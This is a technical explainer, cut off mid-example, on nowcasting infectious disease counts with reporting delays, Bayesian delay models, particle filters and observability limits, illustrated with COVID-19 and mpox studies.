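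This choice matters most on days with few reports. On the log scale, $n$ reports have an error variance of about $1/n$. If yesterday's level is known, the Kalman gain, which is the weight on today's reports, is about $\sigma^2 / (\sigma^2 + 1/n)$. With $\sigma = 0.1$, 200 reports get a weight of 0.67, but 10 reports get only 0.09. When delays are long, today's estimate comes almost entirely from the process model. Lison and colleagues warn that such a nowcast is in effect a weakly informed forecast.

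For the delays, many modellers use a discrete *hazard*. This is the probability $h_{t,d}$ that an event from day $t$ enters the records at delay $d$, given that it hasn't done so earlier. The delay probabilities follow from the hazards:

$$p_{t,d} = h_{t,d} \prod_{i=0}^{d-1} (1 - h_{t,i})$$

In the four-day example the hazards are 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. Three quarters of the events remain after the first day, and a third of those arrive on the next, which is again a quarter of the total. Working with hazards lets the modeller change one of them without having to adjust the others so that the probabilities still add up to one. Lison and colleagues write

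$$\log \frac{h_{t,d}}{1 - h_{t,d}} = \gamma_d + z_t^\top \beta + w_{t+d}^\top \eta$$

Here $\gamma_d$ is a baseline for each delay, the term with $z_t$ lets delays drift over the outbreak, and the term with $w_{t+d}$ depends on the calendar date of the report. In the simulations, the odds that a case enters the records are 80 per cent lower on Sundays. A hazard of 1/3 (odds of 1 to 2) therefore falls to 1/11 (odds of 1 to 10) on a Sunday. Cases not recorded on Sunday can still be recorded on Monday or later, so the model delays these reports rather than losing them. For the Swiss data, the team coded public holidays as Sundays.

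The modeller also has to choose a maximum delay, after which a day's total counts as complete. Without one, the data alone could never determine any day's total. *A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases* (Stoner, Economou and Halliday, 2020) uses 14 days for English hospital deaths, because over 95 per cent of the deaths reported within 28 days had appeared by then. A nowcast with this limit predicts the number of deaths that will be reported within 14 days, which may be lower than the number that occurred.

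Every unknown quantity needs a prior distribution, including the level on the first day, the size of the daily changes, the baseline hazards and the weekday effects. Modellers usually choose weak priors that exclude absurd values but otherwise have little influence on the estimates. The prior for the scatter parameter $\phi$ needs more care, because the data often contain little information about it. Hawryluk and colleagues found that changing this prior altered the width of their intervals but not their central estimates.

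The last step is to fill the empty cells. A Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler draws many sets of parameter values from the posterior. For each set, the computer draws a random count for every empty cell and adds each row's counts to the reports already in it. The distribution of these totals is the nowcast. In the Poisson version of the example, an analyst who knew the delays exactly and ignored the other days would estimate a total of 800 from day four's 200 reports, with a 95 per cent interval from about 700 to 900. In an outbreak a tenth of the size, 20 reports would give an estimate of 80 and an interval from about 50 to 110. Uncertainty about the delays widens both intervals, while information from neighbouring days narrows them.

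### Why this is a state-space model

The model has the same parts as before, although the calculation has no predict and update steps. The hidden state is $\log \lambda_t$, the random walk is the process model, and the distribution of the cell counts is the observation model. Fitting everything at once gives a joint distribution of the hidden states on all days, given all the reports. The marginal distribution for the latest day is the same as an exact filter with the same priors would produce, and the marginals for earlier days are smoothed estimates.

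Each morning's reports fill one diagonal of the triangle, with one new cell for each recent day. A filter that processed these diagonals in turn would need to keep all the recent days in its state, as in the reporting-delay example of the first section. The state would also have to include the unknown delay probabilities, so refitting the whole triangle is simpler.

The link is clearest in *A Bayesian spatio-temporal nowcasting model for public health decision-making and surveillance* (Kline, Hyder and colleagues, 2021), which models COVID-19 cases in Ohio. Each county's state has a level and a growth rate, as in the larger Kalman filter of the previous section, but the growth rate tends to return to a long-run value. The long-run values of neighbouring counties are correlated, which helps in counties with few cases. At each delay, a random share of the cases not yet reported enters the records,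 and the average share depends on the county and the weekday. Fitting 90 days of data took about 20 hours.

Kline and colleagues tested how well the model identified counties with rising cases. They chose four dates in the summer of 2020, gave each method only the reports available on that date, and checked the results against the complete records. They counted a county's cases as rising if it had more cases in its latest week than in the week two weeks earlier. Ohio's official rule required five consecutive days of increase in a seven-day average, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended a rule that first fitted a spline to those averages.

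| Method | Rising counties flagged | Other counties correctly left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio's rule | 20% | 96% |
| Spline rule | 87% | 48% |
| Nowcast, probability of a rise above 0.5 | 83% | 60% |
| Nowcast, probability above 0.7 | 46% | 93% |
| Nowcast, probability above 0.9 | 7% | 100% |

With a threshold of 0.7, the nowcast found more than twice as many rising counties as Ohio's rule, with slightly more false alarms. Its advantage over the spline rule was smaller. Officials could adjust the nowcast's threshold to choose how many false alarms to accept, but a threshold of 0.9 would have missed nearly every rise.

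### When the delays change

If only an eighth of day four's events in the four-day example are reported the same day, perhaps because a laboratory is short of staff, the table shows 100 reports for that day. A model that still assumes a quarter estimates $100/0.25 = 400$ events instead of the true 800. The corrected series is 100, 200, 400 and 400, so the false plateau reappears, now in the nowcast. Under the same assumptions as before, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 330 to 470, well below the true value.

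The 100 day-four reports could come from 800 events with an eighth reported or 400 with a quarter reported, and nobody can tell which from those reports alone. Later reports may help distinguish them. If there were 800 events and the other 700 are reported evenly over the next three days, about 233 will appear on day five, when the model predicts 100. If the model's hazards can vary over time, its estimates of both the delay and the total will then begin to change. But if the missing reports never arrive because the reporting fraction has fallen, the triangle looks just as it would in a smaller outbreak.

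Reporting delays can change quickly. Stoner and colleagues estimate that in five of England's seven regions, the share of hospital deaths reported within two days rose from around 50 per cent to around 70 per cent between 8 and 22 April 2020. An analyst who still assumed 50 per cent on 22 April would have overestimated deaths by about 40 per cent.

During the 2022 mpox outbreak in England, modellers learned of changes in reporting procedures by talking to the people who handled the data. From 30 June, laboratories added a day of processing before they sent in results, and from 6 July they stopped processing tests on Sundays. Overton and colleagues altered the older records to look as if the new procedures had always applied, then fitted their model to the altered data. For cases by date of specimen, the share of final counts inside the 95 per cent intervals rose from 91 to 94 per cent, and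 the other two measures of performance also improved.

The paper uses a different correction for cases by date of first symptoms. The database recorded when a case arrived, but staff typically added the symptom date about two days later, so the recorded delays were too short. Adding two days to the delays reduced a measure of bias from 0.16 to 0.06 but worsened the interval score, which penalises both wide intervals and misses, from 1.28 to 1.82. The paper counts this as an improvement, though by these measures the correction improved the centre of the nowcast and made its intervals worse.

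### How the main designs differ

The best-known systems share most of these layers and differ mainly in how they treat a day's total and how freely the delays can change.

Bastos and colleagues model each cell directly. The logarithm of its mean is a baseline plus one term for the date and one for the delay, and both terms follow random walks. This structure suits integrated nested Laplace approximation (INLA), which replaces sampling with a series of Gaussian approximations and runs much faster. Speed matters because the model supports public warning systems for dengue and severe respiratory illness in Brazil. In Rio de Janeiro, fewer than half of dengue cases enter the records within a week, and at least a tenth are still missing up to nine weeks later.

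McGough and colleagues published NobBS (Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing) in 2020. It also models each cell, but its delay terms are probabilities that add up to one, so the date term is the day's expected total. Hawryluk and colleagues point out that these probabilities stay fixed throughout the window of data used for a fit. Users can shorten the window to keep up with changing delays, but this leaves less data for estimating them. Günther and colleagues instead nowcast COVID-19 in Bavaria with a hazard model that allowed the delays to change during the outbreak.

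Stoner and colleagues' model first generates a day's total deaths from a negative binomial distribution and then divides them among the delays. If a day has unusually many deaths, all the cells in its row tend to be high, so a high first cell suggests that later cells will be high too. A model with independent cells can use that evidence only by changing its estimate of the underlying trend. At each delay, a random share of the remaining deaths enters the records, and Stoner and colleagues' model estimates how much that share varies.

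Hawryluk and colleagues use a *Gaussian process*, a prior over functions that makes nearby points have similar values. They apply it to the entire surface of dates and delays, so the pattern of delays can change over time without the modeller having to specify how.

Stoner and colleagues compared several of these designs using data on English hospital deaths. They emulated a nowcast on each of 20 days, from 15 April to 4 May 2020, for each of seven regions. The table shows the results for deaths on the day of the nowcast, averaged over regions.

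| Model | Root-mean-square error | Average overestimate | Width of 95% interval | Final counts inside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoner and colleagues, full model | 13 | 2 | 48 | 96% |
| Same trends, independent cells | 12 | 3 | 58 | 99% |
| Based on Bastos and colleagues | 17 | 10 | 79 | 99% |
| NobBS | 19 | 13 | 83 | 98% |
| NobBS, 14-day window | 18 | 10 | 70 | 97% |

The model in the second row has the same splines and weekly cycle as the full model but treats the cells as independent, and its central estimates are just as accurate. So modelling the total first narrowed the intervals, while the better accuracy came from how the model represents trends. Deaths were falling throughout the test. The models based on Bastos and colleagues and on NobBS used random walks, in which the expected level stays the same, and Stoner and colleagues think this is probably why those models overestimated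 deaths. A Kalman filter lags in the same way when its assumed growth rate is wrong.

The winning model's developers ran this test themselves. It covered 140 region-days from a single decline, so it can't show which design would do best in a growing epidemic. The model's 95 per cent intervals were also too narrow for the days just before the present, and for one of those days they contained only 84 per cent of final counts.

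The Gaussian process had a smaller advantage over competing models. Hawryluk and colleagues tested seven models, including NobBS, on nine weeks of Brazilian deaths in October and November 2020. Their two-dimensional Gaussian process described the changing delays much better than NobBS and had somewhat lower errors for the weekly totals, but they call the overall accuracy comparable. Two simpler Gaussian-process versions did worse than NobBS. The team also chose the prior settings that had performed best on the observed results, which probably biases the comparison in favor of its own models.

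### Estimating everything together or in steps

Officials often want the reproduction number as well as the number of cases, but many patient records may have a report date and no date of first symptoms. Analysts usually fill in the missing dates first, then correct for late reports, then estimate the reproduction number from the corrected counts. Each step treats the previous step's estimates as data, so the final result omits the uncertainty in those estimates unless the analyst repeats the later steps on many simulated versions of them.

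Filling in missing event dates is a step that can easily go wrong. In the four-day example, 375 reports arrive on day four, and 200 of them concern events of that day, so a report without an event date has a 53 per cent chance of belonging to day four. An analyst who drew its delay from the true distribution would give it only a 25 per cent chance and would place too many events in the past. The right probability depends on how fast the outbreak is growing, which the analyst does not estimate until a later step.

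Lison and colleagues combine the steps in one model. It starts from the number of new infections $I_t$, whose expected value depends on earlier infections and the reproduction number $R_t$:

$$E[I_t] = R_t \sum_{s=1}^{G} \psi_s\, I_{t-s}$$

Here $\psi_s$ is the share of transmission that occurs $s$ days after a person becomes infected. The model delays infections by the incubation period and multiplies them by an assumed reporting fraction to get the expected number of symptom onsets, $\lambda_t$. The hazard model then produces the reporting triangle from $\lambda_t$. Another parameter, the probability that a record includes the onset date, splits each cell into cases with and without one. For cases without an onset date, the model uses only the number reported each day. The random walk is now on $R_t$ rather than on the number of cases. A constant $R_t$ above one means exponential growth,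 so without evidence of a change the model continues the current trend, whereas a random walk on cases predicts no growth.

To compare the approaches, the team simulated 50 versions each of a first and a second epidemic wave, with an average reporting delay of nine days. The stepwise method predicted flat case numbers for the most recent days in every phase, so its predictions were too low during growth and too high during decline. Its final step assumed that $R_t$ would stay at its current value, but its estimates of $R_t$ still drifted toward one because that step used the falsely flat case numbers as data. The joint model scored better during growth and decline. It overshot at the peak when it had data only up to the end of the peak week, because few reports yet reflected the change. The two methods differed little in nowcasts made two weeks later.

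Joint estimation explains only part of the joint model's advantage. When the team gave the stepwise method a smoother that continues exponential trends, the difference shrank mostly to a slight bias. The simulated epidemics also followed the same kind of renewal equation as the joint model, which may have favoured it. A separate test isolated the effect of filling in missing onset dates, using simulated records with 20 to 60 per cent of those dates missing. Drawing delays without regard to the report date made the peak too low. Drawing them correctly, but only once, removed the bias but left the intervals too narrow. The joint model gave wider intervals and better scores for case numbers one or two weeks after the fact, but its estimates of $R_t$ were hardly better.

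The test on real data used Swiss records of 25,831 COVID-19 hospitalisations up to March 2021, a third of them without an onset date. The joint model again scored better in every phase except at the peaks. Early in the first wave, both methods' estimates were too low, presumably because the first few cases made the delays look too short. Both methods' estimates of the reproduction number for the most recent week mostly reflected the prior.

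### How often the intervals missed

About 5 per cent of final counts should fall outside a 95 per cent interval. In the mpox tests, Overton and colleagues found that 2 to 9 per cent did, depending on the version of the model. The figure was 6 per cent for their preferred versions, for both symptom dates and specimen dates.

The test conditions were favourable, though, because the team chose the model's settings on the same data it used for scoring and left June out of the scores for symptom dates. Questionnaires had become optional as the outbreak grew, and the share of cases with a recorded symptom date fell from over 90 per cent before June to about 50 per cent by mid-July. The nowcasts were first too high and then too low during this period, so the published coverage measures the model's performance after the disturbance.

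Coverage can also look good when the intervals are useless. For specimen dates, the intervals from a version of the mpox model with a flexible delay curve missed 6 per cent of final counts, the same as those from the preferred version. But some of their upper limits were absurdly high, which gave an interval score of about $3 \times 10^{17}$, against the preferred version's 3.27.

Experts gave less reliable uncertainty intervals than the models did. Hawryluk and colleagues asked 36 epidemiologists to estimate Brazil's true daily deaths on two dates from the incomplete records. The experts' median estimates were reasonable, off by 55 and 73 deaths, compared with 13 and 72 for the Gaussian process. However, only 36 per cent of their intervals contained the true value on the first date, and 50 per cent on the second.

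Wolffram and colleagues ran a stricter test of the models in Germany, collecting nowcasts of COVID-19 hospitalisations from independent teams from November 2021 to April 2022. The teams submitted their nowcasts before anyone knew the final counts, so they could not tune their models to those counts. The eight methods removed much of the bias from late reporting, but almost all of them gave intervals that were too narrow. Most teams had underestimated how many reports would arrive after very long delays, which also made their nowcasts slightly too low. For the most recent days, the average of all the nowcasts did better than any single method.

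## Particle filters

A particle filter runs the predict and update steps on simulated guesses at the hidden state, called *particles*, instead of on a mean and a variance. It can therefore handle distributions that don't follow a bell curve.

### Where a bell curve fails

Suppose two people are infectious and each infects 1.5 others on average. If the number of new infections follows a Poisson distribution, they have a 5 per cent chance of infecting nobody, which would end the outbreak. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts 4 per cent of its probability below zero and none on exactly zero. Taking logarithms, which made exponential growth linear for the Kalman filter, doesn't help because zero has no logarithm.

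Kalman filters also handle detection thresholds poorly. A virus test gives the same negative result for every concentration below its detection limit. That result should cut off the upper part of the distribution for the estimated concentration and leave the shape of the rest unchanged, but a Kalman update can only shift and narrow the whole distribution.

An observation may also have several separate explanations. *Novel approach to nonlinear/non-Gaussian Bayesian state estimation* (Gordon, Salmond and Smith, 1993) uses a test model in which the observation is the square of the state divided by 20, plus noise. An observation of 5 then points to a state near 10 or near −10. A single Gaussian must either leave out one of these values or be centred near zero, where the state fits the observation badly. The same problem arises with discrete jumps, such as the start of an outbreak, because an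 average of "begun" and "not begun" describes neither case.

### The bootstrap filter

Gordon, Salmond and Smith proposed the *bootstrap filter* for such models. (Stewart and McCarty had published essentially the same idea in 1992 without spelling out the algorithm, according to Johansen (2023), in *The Bootstrap (Particle) Filter*. Their paper had 46 citations by then and the later one 11,029.) The filter starts with $N$ particles drawn from the initial distribution, and repeats four steps for each observation $y_t$:

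1. Simulate each particle forward by drawing its new state from the process model, $\tilde{x}_t^{(i)} \sim p(x_t \mid x_{t-1}^{(i)})$.
2. Weight it by the probability that the new state would produce the observation, $w_t^{(i)} = p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}_t^{(i)})$.
3. Normalise the weights by dividing each by their sum, which gives $W_t^{(i)}$.
4. Resample by drawing $N$ particles from the set with replacement, choosing particle $i$ with probability $W_t^{(i)}$ each time. The new particles all have equal weight.

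The first step is the recursion's predict step, and the next two are its update. Resampling then replaces differences in weight with differences in the number of copies. As $N$ grows, the set of particles approaches the exact posterior.

The modeller must be able to simulate the process model but doesn't need a formula for its probabilities, so any program that generates random epidemics can serve as the process model. The modeller does need a formula for the observation model's probabilities, but this formula is usually much simpler.

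Gordon and colleagues compared a bootstrap filter of 500 particles with the extended Kalman filter over 50 periods of the squared-state model. The extended Kalman filter's 95 per cent region contained the true state only about 30 per cent of the time, whereas the true state fell outside the bootstrap filter's region in only a couple of periods.

### One update by hand

Suppose five particles have equal weights and the predict step has moved them to 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. An observation of 12 arrives, with Gaussian error of standard deviation 1. The weight of a particle at $x$ is then proportional to $e^{-(12-x)^2/2}$, which is 1 for the particle at 12, 0.61 for the one at 11 and 0.14 for the one at 10. Dividing each value by the sum of all five gives the normalised weights.

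| Particle | Normalised weight | Average number of copies after resampling |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.006 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.077 | 0.39 |
| 11 | 0.346 | 1.73 |
| 12 | 0.570 | 2.85 |

The weighted mean is about 11.5. A Kalman filter whose prediction had the same mean (10) and variance (2) would give 11.3, so even five particles come close here.

Two of the five particles have over 90 per cent of the weight. The *effective sample size* measures this concentration:

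$$\text{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(W_t^{(i)}\right)^2}$$

The effective sample size equals $N$ when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight. Here it is about 2.2, so the estimate is roughly as reliable as one from 2.2 equally weighted particles.

### What resampling does and what it costs

Without resampling, each particle's weight would be multiplied by a new factor every period, and small differences in fit would compound. If the five particles stayed where they are and the next four observations were also 12, the effective sample size would drop to about 1.2. The filter would then spend four fifths of its computing time on particles that hardly affect the estimate. This problem is called *weight degeneracy*. Resampling removes most of the particles that fit poorly and makes several copies of those that fit well, and the process noise then moves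 the copies apart.

But resampling is random, so the mean of the five resampled particles typically differs from 11.5 by about 0.3. The particle at 10 disappears in two resamplings out of three, although a state of 10 remains plausible. To limit this loss, many filters resample only when the effective sample size falls below $N/2$. Our example, at 2.2, is just under its limit of 2.5. Systematic resampling, one of the less random ways to draw the copies, would always give the particle at 12 two or three copies.

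Resampling also reduces the number of distinct histories. Even with equal weights, each random draw leaves out about 37 per cent of the particles in a large filter. After about $2N$ periods on average, all remaining particles descend from a single original one, and this happens much sooner when the weights are unequal. The estimate of the present may still be good, since the latest states differ, but estimates of the distant past rely on very few simulated histories. A common remedy is *fixed-lag resampling*, which resamples only the most recent part of each history.

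If the process model has no noise, copies of a particle made during resampling never separate, and Gordon and colleagues warn that all the particles may quickly collapse to a single value. They suggest adding a small random jitter after resampling. The jitter has to be large enough to spread out tight clusters without blurring the distribution.

### How many particles

The number of particles needed can grow very quickly with the number of components in the state. Suppose each component has its own observation and the same mismatch as in the example. For one component, the effective sample size is 44 per cent of the number of particles. A particle's weight is the product of the weights for its components, so with 10 independent components the effective share is $0.44^{10}$, or about 0.03 per cent. An effective sample of 100 then requires about 340,000 particles. With 20 components, it requires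 more than a billion.

Independent components need no more particles than a single one if each has its own filter. Gordon and colleagues expected the same of the bootstrap filter, but it gives the whole particle one weight, so it discards a good guess about one component along with a bad guess about another. *Sequential Bayesian analysis of time-varying transmission in stratified epidemic renewal models* (2026) deals with this by resampling a divided population in blocks, which introduces an approximation. Künsch (2013) describes the ensemble Kalman filter as more stable when the state has many components.

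### When no particle is in the right place

Suppose the observation in the five-particle example had been 30 instead of 12. All five particles fit it very poorly, but the one at 12 fits about a hundred million times better than the one at 11. After normalisation it has practically all the weight, so the filter's estimate is 12, with a spread of almost zero. A Kalman filter with the same predicted mean and variance would have moved its estimate to 23.3.

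More particles would hardly help. If the predicted distribution is Gaussian with mean 10 and variance 2, one would need more than $10^{20}$ particles to expect even one at 23.3 or beyond. In later periods, the estimate moves toward 30 only as fast as the process noise carries the outermost particles there. Normalising the weights hides the problem, which can be detected from the average weight before normalisation, here below $10^{-70}$.

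A particle filter can miss a jump for two reasons. The process model may give the new regime a probability of zero, in which case even the exact recursion would assign it no weight. Or the model may allow the jump, but so rarely that no particle reaches the new regime in time. The first problem requires changing the model, usually by adding a state component that records the current regime.

Rosato, Murphy and colleagues (2025) use such a model in *Improved Disease Outbreak Detection from Out-of-sequence measurements*. Each day their simulated disease is either in a quiet regime or in an outbreak, which doubles the transmission rate. A quiet period turns into an outbreak with probability 0.001 a day, and an outbreak ends with probability 0.011 a day. Their filter has 512 particles, so if all of them are in the quiet regime, there is a 60 per cent chance that none switches on a given day.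 A filter can recover from a short delay in this model because the first days of an outbreak look much like any other days.

A better *proposal distribution* makes rare switches more common among the particles. The filter draws new states from some distribution $q$ other than the process model and corrects for this in the weight:

$$w_t^{(i)} = \frac{p(y_t \mid \tilde{x}_t^{(i)})\; p(\tilde{x}_t^{(i)} \mid x_{t-1}^{(i)})}{q(\tilde{x}_t^{(i)} \mid x_{t-1}^{(i)}, y_t)}$$

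If the filter switched particles with probability 0.05 instead of 0.001, about 26 of the 512 would enter the outbreak regime each day, each with its weight divided by 50. Their combined weight would be about half that of one ordinary particle, consistent with the process model, but there would now be outbreak particles for the observations to reweight. This works only if informative observations arrive before the filter next resamples, since resampling would remove most particles with such small weights.

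Rosato and colleagues mention this kind of over-sampling, but their main proposal is to simulate the last few days of every particle again whenever new data arrive. With a lag of seven days, each particle gets a new chance to switch on any of eight days, and the probability that none of the 512 switches in that window falls from 60 per cent to under 2 per cent. Late reports can also influence the simulation of the days they refer to. The team tested this on 50 simulated epidemics with one outbreak each, using daily counts plus a second series that arrived three days late. They scored each filter by the chance that it gives a higher outbreak probability to a random outbreak day than to a random quiet one. A lag of seven days raised this score from 0.81 to 0.96. The gain comes partly from having more data, because the version without a lag ignored the late series. The team did not test the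 method on real data.

*Tempering* applies a surprising observation in stages. The filter first raises the weights to a small power, such as one quarter, which in the original five-particle example leaves an effective sample size of 3.8 instead of 2.2. It then resamples, moves the copies apart with a few steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo, and repeats until the powers add up to one. Particles can gradually reach a region that none of them reached in the predict step, if the process model allows it.

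### Learning unknown parameters

So far the modeller has known the parameters, such as the size of the process noise. One could add an unknown parameter to the state, but if it is constant it has no process noise, so resampling soon leaves only one value. A better approach uses a by-product of the filter. The average weight before normalisation estimates the denominator of the update step, $p(y_t \mid y_{1:t-1})$, so the product of these averages over time estimates the likelihood of the parameters $\theta$:

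$$\hat{p}(y_{1:T} \mid \theta) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_t^{(i)} \right)$$

In the five-particle example, the average is 0.140 if the observation error has a standard deviation of 1, and 0.118 if the standard deviation is 2. These figures include the constant in the Gaussian formula, which cancels when the weights are normalised. One observation is therefore only slight evidence for the smaller standard deviation, but a long series can clearly distinguish the two.

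*Particle Markov chain Monte Carlo*, which Andrieu and colleagues introduced in 2010, uses this estimate inside a random walk over parameter values. At each step, the algorithm proposes a new value $\theta'$ near the current $\theta$ and runs a complete particle filter with it. If proposals in both directions are equally likely, it accepts the new value with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\hat{p}(y_{1:T} \mid \theta')\; p(\theta')}{\hat{p}(y_{1:T} \mid \theta)\; p(\theta)}\right)$$

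and otherwise stays where it is. With equal priors and only the observation above, it would accept a move from a standard deviation of 1 to 2 with probability 0.84. Sørensen's method for mood ratings has the same structure, but there a Kalman filter computes the likelihood exactly.

The noise in the particle estimate doesn't distort the result, because the estimate is unbiased. For any number of particles, its average over repeated runs is the true likelihood. The walk eventually samples from the exact posterior, as long as the algorithm keeps the old estimate for the current value instead of recomputing it. *Scalable Inference for Markov Processes with Intractable Likelihoods* (2014) uses the term "exact approximate" for this property.

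Noise does slow the walk down. A run that happens to overestimate the likelihood makes the current value look better than it is, and the algorithm may then reject every proposal for a long time. More particles reduce the noise but make each step slower. Steyn, Parag and colleagues (2025), in *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models*, cite theoretical work showing that the best compromise is a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.3 in the log of the estimate. (Their formula for the log-likelihood divides the sum by $T$, which is inconsistent with the derivation below it. The correct estimate is the plain sum.)

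The walk also has to start again when new data arrive. A related method, SMC², avoids this by keeping many parameter values at once, each with its own particle filter. It weights and resamples the parameter values as well as the states, but needs much more computation per period.

### COVID-19 in New Zealand

Steyn and colleagues applied these methods to New Zealand's first wave of COVID-19, from 26 February to 4 June 2020. Reporting was good, many cases came from abroad, and the government aimed to eliminate the virus.

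The first model has one hidden quantity, the reproduction number $R_t$. Its logarithm follows a random walk, and the number of cases is Poisson with a mean equal to $R_t$ times a weighted sum of earlier cases. The weights reflect an average of 6.5 days between one case and the next. Using the data up to 5 April, the filter estimates that $R_t$ peaked at 6.8, with a 95 per cent interval from 4.9 to 10.3. The posterior has two modes, which a single Gaussian would have merged into one. In one, $R_t$ reached about 7.3 on 17 March, and in the other it reached about 5.8 on 22 March.

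The second model separates infections from reports and local infections from imported ones. Its process model is

$$\log R_t \sim N(\log R_{t-1},\ \sigma^2), \qquad I_t \sim \text{Poisson}\left( R_t \sum_{s} \psi_s\, (I_{t-s} + M_{t-s}) \right)$$

This equation adds imported cases $M_t$ to the renewal equation from Lison and colleagues' nowcast, and $I_t$ counts only local infections. In the observation model, the number of reported cases is negative binomial. It averages $I_t$, and its variance exceeds that of a Poisson count by $\phi I_t^2$, so a larger $\phi$ here means more noise. New infections depend on many earlier days, so each particle stores its recent history, and the filter resamples that history as a unit.

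The team used particle Markov chain Monte Carlo to estimate $\sigma$ at 0.18 and $\phi$ at 0.018, with 1,000 particles for each proposed pair. The run took 800 steps and about 50 seconds on a laptop. The team then ran the filter at 100 parameter values drawn from the posterior, again with 1,000 particles each, so the final intervals account for uncertainty in the parameters.

In this model $R_t$ peaked at 1.7 (interval 1.2 to 2.4) on about 23 March. Steyn and colleagues attribute the drop from the first model's estimate of 6.8 mainly to the imported cases, which that model had treated as local transmission. The first model had seemed to fit the reports well, with 98 per cent of daily counts inside its 95 per cent intervals, but this did not show that its estimate of transmission was right.

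The filter also estimated the probability that the virus had been eliminated locally. The team simulated every particle forward for 28 days, assuming no further imported cases, and counted the share with no new local infections. By 4 June the share was 84.3 per cent, and local transmission had in fact stopped for the time being. A Kalman filter could not have made this calculation directly, because it gives no probability to a count of exactly zero. The estimate depends on the observation model, in which the average number of reports equals the number of infections. If many infections had gone unreported, a run of days without cases would have been weaker evidence of elimination.

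For April to July 2024, when the virus was widespread, Steyn and colleagues changed the algorithm only by adding a delay between infection and report and a separate reporting rate for each day of the week. A version without the weekday rates gave similar estimates of $R_t$, but it treated the weekly pattern as random noise, so its estimate of $\phi$ was 0.073 instead of 0.011. In both versions, all the case counts of the following four weeks fell inside the 95 per cent intervals, which suggests that the intervals were too wide. They suspect that the cause is the random walk, which does not account for any tendency of $R_t$ to return to a typical level.

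## What observations cannot separate, and how a filter goes wrong

Suppose a country has 1,000 new infections a day and the health department records 40 per cent of them. A few weeks later there are 2,000 a day, but the laboratories can't keep up and the department records only 20 per cent. It counts 400 cases a day both times, so an epidemic that has doubled looks the same as one that hasn't changed.

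The number of reports $y_t$ is the number of infections $I_t$ multiplied by the reporting fraction $\rho_t$, the share of infections that are ever reported. (This ignores delays and random error.) Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

$$\log y_t = \log I_t + \log \rho_t$$

The growth rate of the reports is the growth rate of infections plus that of the reporting fraction. If the fraction stays constant, reports and infections grow at the same rate, but the number of infections can't be determined from the reports. If the fraction changes, the growth rates differ too. For example, if infections are steady and the fraction doubles in ten days, the reports double just as they would if infections had doubled.

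*The impact of changes in diagnostic testing practices on estimates of COVID-19* (Pitzer, Chitwood and colleagues, 2020) points out that standard estimates of the reproduction number, $R_t$, remain accurate despite under-reporting only if it is constant. The paper simulates epidemics in a population of one million in which doctors at first detected 10 per cent of cases. The estimates were too high when that share rose steadily and too low when it fell. An abrupt change in the rules about who could get a test temporarily distorted estimates of $R_t$ by up to a factor of two.

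Such changes happened in practice. *Reconstructing the early global dynamics of under-ascertained COVID-19 cases and infections* reports that the share of cases detected fell substantially in many countries as their first wave peaked.

### What test counts add

A health department that tests more people usually finds more cases, even if infections stay the same. *Daily profile of COVID-19 infections in Europe* corrects for this by subtracting the growth rate of tests from the growth rate of cases. If cases grow by 10 per cent a day and tests by 6 per cent, the corrected growth rate is 4 per cent.

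This correction works if the number of infected people tested rises in proportion to the number of tests. But in some of Pitzer and colleagues' simulations, the extra tests go to people with similar symptoms caused by a different illness. The department then finds the same share of infections as before, so the uncorrected estimate of 10 per cent growth is right and the correction makes it wrong.

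In the United States, the share of people testing positive fell from 20–25 per cent in early March 2020 to around 15 per cent in the middle of the month. Pitzer and colleagues thought that growing test capacity was the likely reason, so they trusted the case counts and estimated a basic reproduction number of 3.45. Their 95 per cent interval, from 3.44 to 3.46, covers only the uncertainty in the growth rate, not the uncertainty about reporting. After mid-March the share of positive tests rose again. The totals can't show whether states were finding more of their infections, in which case the latest estimates of $R_t$ were probably too high, or were running out of tests and saving them for the people most likely to be infected.

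The team suggests fitting the model once to cases and once to tests, and treating the two results as rough limits. This doesn't help if reporting delays change, because a longer delay distorts the growth estimate but leaves the share of positive tests roughly unchanged.

### Kalman's observability condition

Kalman gave an exact condition for when observations determine a hidden state. Take a linear model without noise, so that $x_t = F x_{t-1}$ and $y_t = H x_t$. The observations are then $Hx_0$, $HFx_0$, $HF^2x_0$ and so on. For a state with $n$ components, the *observability matrix* stacks the first $n$ of these multipliers:

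$$O = \begin{pmatrix} H \\ HF \\ \vdots \\ HF^{\,n-1} \end{pmatrix}$$

The data determine the state only if this matrix has rank $n$, that is, if $n$ of its rows are independent. If the rank is lower, more data won't help, because every later row is a combination of rows already in the matrix. *Identifiability* is the same idea for any model. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it.

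Now let the state be the logarithm of infections and the logarithm of the reporting fraction, both constant. $F$ is the identity matrix, and the reports depend on the sum, so $H = (1\ \ 1)$ and

$$O = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are the same, so the rank is one and the reports determine only the sum. Adding growth rates to the state gives the result from the start of this section.

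| Components of the state | Rank | What the reports determine |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of infections and of the reporting fraction | 1 of 2 | The sum of the log levels |
| The same, with steady growth in infections | 2 of 3 | That sum, and the growth of infections |
| The same, with steady growth in both | 2 of 4 | That sum, and the sum of the two growth rates |

The condition depends on the process model, so we can sometimes separate two quantities by assuming that they behave differently. If infections have no weekly rhythm, any such rhythm in the reports must come from the reporting system. Steyn and colleagues used this assumption to estimate how reporting in New Zealand varied by weekday. But the rhythm gives no information about the average reporting fraction over the week.

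### The filter returns an answer anyway

A Kalman filter will run even on a model whose observability matrix has too low a rank, and it returns a mean and a variance for every component. Suppose two analysts, Anna and Ben, both start from 1,000 infections a day and a reporting fraction of 40 per cent, so they expect 400 reports a day. Anna is unsure about infections, with a standard deviation of one doubling, and fairly sure about the fraction, with half a doubling. Ben's standard deviations are the other way round. The department then reports 800 cases a day for months.

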